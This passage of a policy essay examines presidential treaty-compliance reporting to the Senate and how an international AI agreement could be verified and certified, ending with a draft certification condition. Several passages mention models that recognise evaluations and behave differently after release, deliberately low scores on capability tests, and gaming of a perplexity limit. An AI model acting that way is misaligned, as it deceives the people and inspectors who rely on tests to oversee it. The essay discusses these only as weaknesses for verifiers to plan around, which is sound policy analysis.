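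The reporting duties remained in law after the withdrawal. In a May 2019 letter to Mike Pompeo, the Democratic chairmen of three House committees complained that at least two of the 180-day reports were overdue. They argued that the duty did not depend on the United States remaining in the deal, and the act contains no clause ending it on withdrawal. The Senate's conditions on New START, by contrast, lapsed with the treaty. A statute can keep information coming after an agreement fails, but only if the administration obeys it.

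### Explaining and consulting

Most treaty conditions carry no penalty of either kind, which probably made the New START reports more candid. In 2023 the State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russian compliance, and this did not end the treaty, which the Biden administration wanted to keep. If American participation had depended on the certification, officials would have had a reason to treat the blocked inspections as a technicality.

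The comparison with Pakistan is an imperfect test of this, however. Reagan was protecting a partner, whereas the Biden administration was accusing Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier and which it had little diplomatic reason to spare. When the consequence is mild, officials may therefore report honestly on adversaries but still be reluctant to embarrass a partner.

Presidents can also easily ignore a mild consequence. The START I report of 1993 barely made the comparison that the Senate had required, and no president appears to have sought the Senate resolution of support that Condition 13 on the Chemical Weapons Convention calls for. No president faced any consequences for either failure. Consultation gives senators a chance to object, so its value depends on whether enough of them want to.

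### Late and missing reports

Officials can also put off an awkward finding by delivering a report late. The best-documented example comes from another statute, the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act. Every six months, the president must name foreign people and companies credibly reported to have traded certain weapons-related goods with those countries. The president may then impose sanctions on them and must justify any decision not to.

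The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined these reports in *Nonproliferation* (2015). The State Department had delivered six of the required 18, at intervals averaging 16 months. It took almost three years to prepare the December 2014 report, and until it delivered that report, it could not use the act to sanction 23 people and companies for trade in 2011. Officials at the department told GAO that negotiations and relations with other countries could cause delay. Ed Royce, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, drew attention to this in the committee's *Chairman Royce Demands Obama Administration Comply with Law*, because the administration was then negotiating with Iran.

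Diplomacy caused only some of the delay. The department also handled all of a calendar year's cases together, so one difficult case could hold up the rest. It agreed with GAO's recommendation to speed up, but GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented. In May 2019 the department issued its report on trade in 2016.

The annual compliance report, which does not trigger sanctions in this way, has also often been late or missing. George W. Bush's administration produced only two in eight years, in 2001 and 2005, according to a Just Security article by someone who had worked in the bureau that drafts the report. Republicans in Congress said little about this, but they complained much more when the Obama administration, which produced reports regularly from 2010, missed its deadlines. The 2012 report came out in August, and the Heritage Foundation called it "an exercise in ambiguity".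 The 2014 report, which contained the first finding against Russia under the INF Treaty, came out in July.

Ordinary slowness probably explains much of this. In *International Commitments* (2026), GAO studied a simpler duty, sending Congress the texts of new international agreements and important non-binding arrangements. This does not require officials to judge another government's conduct, yet the State Department sent 90 of 311 texts late between October 2023 and March 2025. It told Congress about one agreement almost five months after concluding it. GAO found that the department did not track whether its own bureaus and other agencies were submitting their texts on time.

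Congress has tried to make the compliance report harder to neglect, and the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* records the changes. In 1999 Congress required the State Department to keep discussing each significant compliance question, including those raised since 1995, until it had reported in detail how the question was resolved. In 2002 it gave the department more time by moving the deadline from 31 January to 15 April. In 2015 it required the director of national intelligence to send Congress a separate assessment of other countries' compliance by 15 June if the president misses the April deadline.

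The substitute is well designed, because a president who delays the report loses some control over what Congress reads. It does not need a penalty from Congress or action by a court. But the president can avoid it by delivering any report by 15 April, however incomplete.

### The dispute over the 2019 report

In April 2019, the State Department put an unclassified compliance report on its website, took it down, and restored it the next day without explanation. It was 12 pages long, down from 45 the year before. Reuters' *Dispute flares among U.S. officials over Trump administration Iran arms control report* reported that it omitted the usual assessments of Russia's compliance with the INF Treaty and New START. The report had five paragraphs headed "country concerns" instead of detailed assessments of several countries under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

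Much of the rest concerned Iran. The department wrote that Iran's decision to keep an archive of its past nuclear work raised questions about whether it planned to resume a weapons programme. The department did not mention that American intelligence agencies and international inspectors had judged that Iran ended that programme in 2003 and had complied with the 2015 deal.

Five people told Reuters that the report had caused a dispute with intelligence agencies and within the State Department, where some officials thought it slanted. Three of them described a disagreement between Yleem Poblete, the assistant secretary whose office drafted the report, and her superior, Andrea Thompson. Two said Poblete had wanted to include news stories and opinion pieces. The department replied that its judgement on Iran was based on a careful assessment of all relevant information. It said it had published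 the short version to meet the deadline, and that a longer one would follow once officials had decided what they could declassify.

Just Security's contributor objected to the report's method as well as its length, and wrote that a compliance report should assess what countries have done, while this one dwelt on what Iran might do. The intelligence agencies already had other publications for such forecasts.

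The three House chairmen had read the classified annex, and their complaint about secrecy is particularly strong. They wrote that the annex contained dozens of paragraphs that officials had marked unclassified, many similar to passages in earlier public reports. The law allows classified annexes, and intelligence agencies need them to protect sources, but that need cannot justify withholding paragraphs that the officials who wrote them consider safe to publish. Classification can also make a weak public report look cautious, because outsiders cannot tell what the annex adds.

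The chairmen asked Pompeo for a briefing and documents by 23 May. Reuters reported that the State Department missed the deadline. The chairmen had no quick way to compel an answer.

The department released the full report, which included the finding that Russia had continued to violate the INF Treaty, on 22 August, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*. The United States had left the treaty 20 days earlier, so Congress and the public did not have that year's detailed unclassified account during the six-month notice period for withdrawal, although the accusation was already well known.

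The full version drew the opposite accusation. Rosen (2019), in *Sources say Pompeo Aides 'Softened' Iran Report Despite Signals Intelligence*, reported that the published text left out intercepted evidence, described in an earlier draft, of Iranian attempts to buy nuclear-related items. Both accusations relied largely on unnamed officials, and they could both be true of different drafts. But anyone could check the change in the April report's length and contents, and on that evidence the department had not given Congress the detailed public assessment that the law required.

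It did the same in April 2020, when it published only an executive summary (Loftis, 2020, *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report*). The 2024 and 2025 reports are both dated April. The U.S. State Department published 51 pages in 2025, with New START and the Non-Proliferation Treaty back in their usual places.

There is no sign of a public report for 2026, although Congress may have received one. The State Department reorganised its security bureaus in July 2025, and DiNanno (2026), the under secretary who now oversees them, told senators in March that arms control was only one part of an expanded portfolio. Both chambers' foreign affairs committees held oversight hearings that month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), so members could have asked about the report three weeks before it was due. If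 the president missed the deadline, the director of national intelligence had to send Congress a separate assessment by 15 June.

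## What could a president certify about compliance with an AI agreement?

As of December 2026, a president could probably certify that another country's list of large AI data centres matched what American intelligence had found. The president could not honestly certify much about what the chips inside had computed, because engineers still have to build or stress-test much of the equipment for checking that. Even a true certification could reveal little about how capable the other country's AI had become, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing.

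An agreement might contain any of these four commitments:

| Commitment | Evidence of compliance | What national technical means could see | What needs inspections or company cooperation | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare large data centres and chips | A list of sites, owners, users and chips that agrees with sales records and inspections | Large buildings, power lines and cooling equipment | Counting the chips and learning who rents them | Chips in disguised sites or in third countries |
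| Cap training compute | Records of each training run, and an account of all other chip use | Signs that a site is operating, but not what it is computing | Code, data, and measurements of power or network traffic | A large run disguised as other work |
| Test safety before release | Test results, and proof that the developer released the version it tested | Almost nothing before release | Nearly everything | Failed tests, and private use of an untested model |
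| Limit measured capability | Scores for every large model on an agreed test | Almost nothing | Access to the models | Models kept from the testers, and deliberately low scores |

### What can verifiers use?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describe six "layers" of verification. Three depend mainly on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The other three depend on technology:

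- security features built into AI chips, which could make each chip keep a record of its work
- network taps, which would copy the data passing between chips and compare it with what the developer declared
- sensors such as power meters, which would show roughly how much computing a site had done

Whichever layers they use, verifiers have to check that a country has described its declared computing truthfully, that this computing obeys the rules, that declared data centres are doing no secret work, and that no data centres are missing from the declaration. A government that wants to cheat will try to evade whichever check is weakest. If verifiers had a 95% chance of spotting a false training record but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, it would hide a data centre and be caught about 20% of the time.

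Baker and colleagues think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. But they expect the three technical layers to remain open to circumvention until research advances substantially, and they call the effectiveness of the three human layers unclear. They give no probability that any layer would catch a violation, though they mention 90% as a level of confidence in compliance that a verifier might accept.

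A president would struggle to reach 90% confidence with the human layers alone. Suppose the president initially thinks that cheating is as likely as not, and that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each have an independent, even chance of exposing it. If all three find nothing, the president can be about 89% confident that the other country is complying. But a government that frightens off whistleblowers will probably also coach the staff whom inspectors interview. If the three layers overlap so much that together they provide no more evidence than one would, confidence falls to 67%.

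Satellites can count missile silos, but they would help less with AI because a data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a powerful new model or answering customers' questions. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to the six layers. Their intelligence layer also includes human sources, hacking and intercepted communications, which might reveal what a site is doing. It is the only layer that the United States could perhaps use without the other country's consent. But secret intelligence is hard for outsiders to check, and NATO governments took years to fully endorse the American finding on Russia's 9M729 missile.

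Some of the technical methods partly exist. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, a chip feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing it to each other. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could hack the current versions. They also list network taps, tamper-proof enclosures and the software for interpreting measurements as work still to do. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called for exercises in which experts act as cheaters and try to defeat a verification system, and Baker and colleagues were still calling for them a year later.

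### Declared data centres and chips

A commitment to declare data centres is the easiest of the four to check, because large data centres are hard to hide and their locations are less sensitive than the models inside. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though the lists could help the other side choose targets.

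The main difficulty is the number of chips, because a small error in counting them could hide a large training run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's AI computing power is equivalent to about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, around 32,000 of them could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. That is a very large training run, but it would use only 0.16% of the world's supply. If a country declared the equivalent of 3 million H100s and inspectors could count them to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 30,000 chips, almost enough for a secret run of that size.

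The company that owns AI chips may also not be the one using them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but developers rent much of the computing they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the example of Anthropic renting chips from Google. Even an accurate list of owners would not show which developer could train the largest model, so Baker and colleagues would require countries to declare both who owns the chips and what the chips are being used for.

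Renting chips also makes it harder to decide whom to blame. If a foreign company secretly trained a banned model on rented chips, the president would have to judge whether the cloud provider or the government knew. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers and host governments to report violations. They would often be able to notice a violation before international inspectors did, so failing to report it would count against them.

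The undeclared SS-23s in Eastern Europe show why a certification should not go beyond what the United States has seen. Chips are smaller than missiles, companies trade them legally, and a country could rent them from a state that never joined the agreement. A president could reasonably certify that inspectors had found the declared chips at the declared sites, and that American intelligence knew of no other large site. To certify that no other large site existed, the president would need much better records of where manufacturers' chips had gone.

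### A cap on training compute

To verify a cap, inspectors would have to confirm the size of each declared training run and show that no chips were free for an undeclared one.

To show that it had described a training run accurately, a developer could give inspectors its code, its data and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training on chips that both sides trusted. If the results matched, the description would probably be accurate. To look for undeclared computing, inspectors would use power meters to estimate how much computing the site had done, then subtract the declared work. Researchers still need better ways to estimate computing from power use, and to detect code and data designed to fool the repeated runs.

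Measurement errors could also hide some chip use. If inspectors could account for chip use at a 100,000-chip site only to within 5%, the developer might secretly use the equivalent of 5,000 chips. Whether that would be dangerous depends on how much a developer can do with that many chips, which changes every year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. Suppose a treaty caps every training run at 10^26 operations, and a developer today needs exactly that many to give a model some dangerous capability. At that rate, the developer would need 10^26 / 6^t operations after t years.

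| Time | Operations needed for the same capability | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | What a run at the cap would be worth at today's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | about 32,000 | 10^26 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | about 5,400 | 6 × 10^26 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 900 | 3.6 × 10^27 |

The president could truthfully certify in both years that nobody had exceeded the cap. Yet after two years, a developer could reach the dangerous capability with less than 3% of the permitted compute, or use all of it to train a model that would require 36 times as much compute at today's efficiency. The certification would badly mislead senators who took it as evidence that foreign AI had stopped advancing.

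The treaty could lower the cap sixfold each year, but a falling cap would be much harder to verify. Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Within two years, inspectors would have to find runs on about 900 chips, or fewer if the chips had improved. Countries would have to choose between a fixed cap they could check, which would constrain AI capabilities less every year, and a falling cap that kept constraining them but might soon be impossible to check. Baker and colleagues accept that a limit on a particular capability probably can't hold forever, and see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models while countries prepare defences.

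The sixfold figure is an estimate of past progress, and future progress may differ. Slower progress would give inspectors more time but would not remove the problem. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the dangerous capability would need just 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years.

Developers have already built better models with less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI, short of time and facing strong competition, focused on the later stages of training on a smaller model. A cap just high enough to allow GPT-4.5 would also have allowed GPT-5. Developers also run many experiments to find efficient methods before they begin a large run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A cap on each run would not limit the total compute used for these experiments, and the experiments would help developers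 get more from every run the cap allowed.

### Outside estimates of training compute

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported. Anthropic had corrected a similar mistake before, when it contacted a writer to explain that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model, according to a note from the writer that Willison (2025) posted.

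The disclosure suggests that an outsider who relies on public information could accuse a compliant developer of breaking a cap. American analysts made a similar mistake with Soviet nuclear tests. Intelligence agencies know more than the public, so their estimates may be better. Officials could also use American companies' confidential figures to correct their estimates of foreign training runs, but that correction might be wrong for foreign developers. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a correction based on Claude could make a foreign developer's run look smaller than it was.

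McCandlish also warned that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 operations would miss some capable models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. In the example above, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need fewer than 10^25 after about 15 months.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried about Anthropic's figures because many proposed agreements assume that verifiers can find any group of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied, reasonably, that Anthropic had said "most", which leaves room for its strongest models to have used more. If dangerous capabilities appear only in the very largest models, a cap could still be useful for a while.

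### Safety tests before release

A president could certify more easily that a developer had run the agreed tests than that its model was safe.

Developers already test how much their models would help someone carry out a biological attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, describes a test in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in success between the two groups shows how much the model helps. Some developers also specify in advance which capabilities they would consider intolerably risky without safeguards.

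Once a foreign company released a model to the public, American officials could test it without anyone's cooperation, but their tests would not show whether the company had tested it before release. Baker and colleagues add that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and give them specially prepared answers, and that testing public products reveals nothing about models kept for private use. A government could follow the rule for every public release while its cyber forces used an untested model.

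Even a willing company has to supply a lot of information. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assessed part of an Anthropic risk report, the outside evaluator METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including the company's internal tests and monitoring. A foreign developer would be much less willing to give such material to the American government. Confidential computing could eventually help by letting inspectors run secret tests on a secret model and take away only the result.

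The tests may also become less reliable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects new models to become more aware of when people are evaluating them (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently after release. A president could then truthfully certify that every declared model had passed, even though some were dangerous.

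*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a more ambitious rule, under which an international body would approve a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The paper substitutes a limit on training compute because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to say what a safety case should contain. Inspectors can measure compute, but they cannot determine from it whether a model is safe.

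### A limit on measured capability

An agreement could avoid the weaknesses of a compute cap by limiting what models can do instead. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a way to measure what models can do.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by how well they predict text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a text of N tokens is

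loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A lower figure means better predictions, and a loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing each time between two equally likely tokens. Developers measure the loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

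Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expected major new capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's measure. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A president could not certify compliance with a limit that nobody had set or agreed to check.

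The measure's advantages are that it is numerical, companies have tracked it for years, and it can show sudden progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year. Models would take almost 11 months to cross Pachocki's window at the earlier rate but about seven weeks at the later one, so a certification could be out of date before senators had discussed it.

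Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but identified three drawbacks.

First, the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model before the stronger one.

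Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily game the measure by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. If one token in 1,000 contained a Z and the model assigned each of those tokens a one-in-a-million probability, its loss would rise by about 0.014, enough to hide more than seven months of progress at the pre-2026 rate.

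The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that acts against its developers' intentions. According to ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技), Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Outside the two companies, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tried to measure how much progress a limit would miss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That could still be worth having. Larsen and colleagues thought a temporary limit would do some good, though less than other proposals.

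Comparing different countries' models would raise further problems. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700, the average loss per token is 0.70 for a model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and 0.50 for one that splits it into 1,400. Negotiators could solve this by measuring loss per character, but choosing the text is harder. OpenAI used its own private code, which a foreign government could not inspect. If OpenAI published the code, developers could train their models on it and improve their scores without making the models more capable. Inspectors would need a secret text and a trusted way to test every model on it.

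There may be no perfect measure of AI capability. Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that every measure captures something related to capability but not identical to it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, so whether progress seems to be speeding up can depend on which measure an agreement uses.

Arms control treaties have long used imperfect measures. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, which was inaccurate, but neither country could remove bombers from the count by changing a setting. A measure of AI capability would also have to be hard to manipulate, and loss is not. Tests of finished models would be better, but a developer trying to stay under a limit has a reason to make its model do badly on them, and a low score shows only that the testers did not bring out a higher one. A president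 could therefore certify that no declared model had exceeded the agreed score, but could not certify that no model was capable of exceeding it.

Kaplan proposed tracking not only the loss but also how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These additional measures are closer to what senators would want to know. But the research speedup depends on how a company's researchers work, which satellites can't observe and the company has commercial reasons to keep secret.

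## How could a certification condition for an AI agreement be written?

A condition for an AI treaty could ask the president to certify only what American officials can check, and to report on the rest often enough for senators to learn of problems in time to respond. Published proposals for AI treaties deal mainly with governments' obligations to one another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work towards AI far more capable than people. The treaty would use mandatory reporting, intelligence and challenge inspections to find and track AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also covers what countries would report about themselves. No senator appears to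 have proposed what a president should tell the Senate.

The draft below is the author's own illustration. The arguments for its terms are also the author's unless a source is named. The draft assumes a treaty that requires countries to declare large data centres and limits the compute used to train each AI model.

> (1) Monitoring. Before the United States deposits its instrument of ratification, and every year afterwards, the President shall certify to the Senate that the United States can detect, in time to respond effectively, a militarily significant violation of the duty to declare data centres. The President may not delegate this duty. With each certification, the Director of National Intelligence shall report how likely the United States is to detect a violation of each limit in the treaty within 90 days, and how many chips a militarily significant violation would require.
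>
> (2) Compliance. Within 30 days after each quarter, the President shall report to the Senate whether the United States has found a violation by any party, has a compliance concern, or has found neither. The fourth report each year shall set out the evidence in full. The President shall publish each finding with reasons, and may put intelligence sources and company secrets in a classified annex.
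>
> (3) Notice. The President shall inform the Senate within 10 days of receiving credible information that a party may have committed a militarily significant violation or has blocked an inspection.
>
> (4) Response. Within 30 days of that notice, the President shall determine whether the party has violated the treaty. If the President makes no determination, the Director of National Intelligence shall send the Senate an assessment. If a violation continues for 90 days after the determination or assessment, the President shall report whether staying in the treaty serves the national interest, and the Senate shall vote on a resolution stating its own view.
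>
> (5) Updating. In each quarterly report, the President shall estimate how much training compute a developer needs to reach the capabilities that the cap is meant to prevent. If that amount has halved since the parties last set the cap, the President shall propose a lower cap or explain why not. The President shall consult the Senate at least 15 days before agreeing to any change.

### Who certifies, and to what standard

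The draft requires the president to sign the monitoring certification because an under secretary ended up responsible for making the later New START certifications. Wording the Senate had already used in Condition 5 on the Chemical Weapons Convention would have prevented this. That condition, which restricts what intelligence the United States may share with the OPCW, provides that the president "may not delegate or assign" the duties concerned.

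Intelligence officials would rightly supply the probabilities, but their director could have a conflict of interest. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence in December 2026, also chairs the White House task force that deals with AI companies, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). If that task force helped negotiate a treaty, Clayton would be assessing his own work, which was Ford's objection to Gottemoeller's two roles. The Senate could reduce the problem by asking for a National Intelligence Estimate, to which all the intelligence agencies contribute.

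The certification uses Nitze's standard of effective verification but applies it only to the declaration of data centres. A president could not yet honestly certify that the United States would catch every breach of a compute cap, so for the cap the draft requires an estimate of the probability of detecting a breach. This is much like Condition 10 on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires a report of the intelligence agencies' confidence in each monitoring task.

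The number of chips matters because fewer will probably be needed for the same training run over time. If algorithms become six times more efficient in a year, a run that needs 32,000 H100s today will need about 5,400. Suppose American agencies have a 90% chance of finding a hidden site with 32,000 chips and a 40% chance of finding one with 5,400. The president could certify effective monitoring in the first year but probably not in the second, even though the satellites and analysts were as good as before. Without the chip figure, senators might blame the agencies for the change, or fail to notice that an unchanged certification had become false.

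The president never has to certify in the quarterly report that a party is complying. At best, the president reports that the United States has found neither a violation nor grounds for concern, because inspections that find no problems cannot prove much more.

### What senators and the public would see

The president would publish findings and reasons, so that officials could not hide a weak report behind a classified annex, as House chairmen suspected them of doing in 2019. A similar complaint has already come up in AI policy. According to Newsday (2026), Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that lets the government examine the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before their release, if the developers agree. In September a group of policy advocates asked him to publish the framework for these reviews (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Their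 request was reasonable, because Congress cannot judge what it means for a model to pass if it doesn't know what the government tests for.

The intelligence director's estimates of how likely the United States is to find hidden sites of each size belong in the classified annex, where senators on the relevant committees would see them. Publishing these estimates would help anyone planning to build a hidden site.

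### What follows a violation

The draft attaches no automatic penalty to a bad report, because the aid cut-off for Pakistan gave presidents a reason to sign doubtful certifications. It does force some decisions, including a Senate vote about four months after the first notice. That vote would happen without a request from the president, whereas Condition 13 on the chemical convention relies on the president to ask for a Senate resolution.

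The president could ignore the result, because a Senate resolution does not bind the president. A later Senate could also change the procedure, since the Senate controls its own rules. It might be safer to put the promise of a vote in a separate standing order. But senators would at least have to go on record, which they have avoided doing over Russia and Syria.

### How often should the president report?

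The usual annual interval suits missiles, which countries take years to build. AI changes faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured progress for the evaluator METR by the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. That length doubles about every 3.6 months, so over t months it grows by a factor of

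2^(t/3.6)

which comes to about 10 over a year. Public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours. At the same rate they would manage about 270 hours a year later, or nearly seven working weeks.

The delay can be longer than the interval between reports, because officials need time to write each report. The State Department's general compliance report is due on 15 April and covers the previous calendar year, so Congress might first read in April 2028 about something that happened in January 2027.

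| Rule | Longest wait | Growth in task length during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report on the previous calendar year, due 15 April | 15.5 months | about 20 times |
| Quarterly report, due 30 days after the quarter | 4 months | about 2.2 times |
| Notice within 10 days | 10 days after officials receive credible information | about 7% |

These figures depend on METR's trend, which looks fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Doubling times in that range mean that task lengths grow by a factor of roughly 8 to 13 a year. The task lengths themselves are much less certain. One plausible kind of error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the draft doesn't use task length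 as a legal trigger. If the treaty imposed new duties when models reached 100-hour tasks, an error of that size could bring the duties forward or delay them by more than four months.

A more basic objection is that tests exaggerate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those AI could handle at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam adds that task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Slower growth would reduce the problem with an annual report but not solve it. If task length doubled only every 7.2 months, half METR's rate, it would still grow more than fourfold over a 15.5-month wait.

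If full compliance reports on AI were due every quarter, they would probably arrive late or just repeat the previous report. The State Department fell far behind on its nonproliferation reports on Iran, North Korea and Syria, even though they were due only twice a year. The draft therefore asks for three short reports and one long one each year. Senators already expected quarterly briefings on New START and the chemical convention, so this is a smaller change than it might seem.

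Notices are the quickest, but they can't replace regular reports. A president decides when information is credible, and if no notice comes, senators can't tell whether nothing has happened or nobody has looked. With a quarterly report, officials have to say whether or not something has happened. Notices are most useful for events that are hard to dispute, such as a refusal to admit inspectors.

### Updating the cap

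A fixed cap becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve, so the treaty needs a way to lower it. The Senate has set an adjustable limit before, though only on money. Condition 22 on the Chemical Weapons Convention limits American payments to the OPCW to $25 million a year and has an official adjust the limit every three years for changes in consumer prices.

An AI agreement could not simply copy this. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, the same amount of compute would be 216 times as effective after three years. There is also no accepted index of AI efficiency comparable to the consumer price index, so an automatic formula would lead to disputes about the index. The draft instead has officials estimate the compute needed and respond when it has halved. It would halve about every four and a half months if efficiency rose sixfold a year, and about every seven and a half months if efficiency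 rose threefold.

The harder legal problem is whether each new cap needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. They would let governments change both thresholds after the treaty took effect, and would require only a small number of governments to agree so that changes could be made quickly. That makes sense for the technology, but it might bind the United States to thresholds the Senate had not consented to.

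The Senate has two models for staying involved when changes to a treaty are proposed. Under Condition 23 on the chemical convention, the president must tell the Foreign Relations Committee within 10 days when anyone proposes adding a chemical to the controlled lists. A report on the likely effects on American industry, national security and inspections must follow within 60 days, or sooner if the OPCW's Executive Council recommends the change. Before the council acts, the president must also consult the Senate on whether to object. Under Condition 8 on New START, according to the Congressional Record, the president had to consult the committee's chairman and senior minority member 15 days before certain meetings with Russia about whether a proposed measure would amount to an amendment that needed the Senate's consent.

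A treaty could avoid many of these disputes by setting a range for the cap. If the Senate consented to any cap between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, the president could agree to lower it within that range after consulting senators. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, even this hundredfold range would last only about two and a half years, and the president would then need the Senate's consent again.

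### Inspecting American companies

The United States could hardly inspect foreign data centres without admitting foreign or international inspectors to its own. American AI companies would then have a strong interest in the Senate's conditions, as chemical companies did in 1997. The Senate protected the chemical companies with three conditions that year, each of which would work differently for AI.

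Condition 16 concerns leaked trade secrets. If the president finds persuasive information that an OPCW employee wilfully disclosed an American company's confidential information and caused it a loss, the president must notify Congress within 30 days. The president then has 270 days to certify that the OPCW has waived the employee's immunity from legal proceedings. Until the president does so, or certifies that the matter has been settled to the company's satisfaction, the United States withholds half its contribution to the OPCW's regular budget.

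Under the original limit on American payments, that penalty could not exceed $12.5 million a year. The theft of a leading AI model could cost its developer far more, and nobody can take back a copied file. An AI condition would do better to follow Condition 5, which bars the United States from giving the OPCW intelligence until the president has certified that procedures exist to protect it. The Senate could likewise require the president to certify the inspectors' security before they had access to any American model. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their own treaty, so this requirement would not be an excuse for obstruction.

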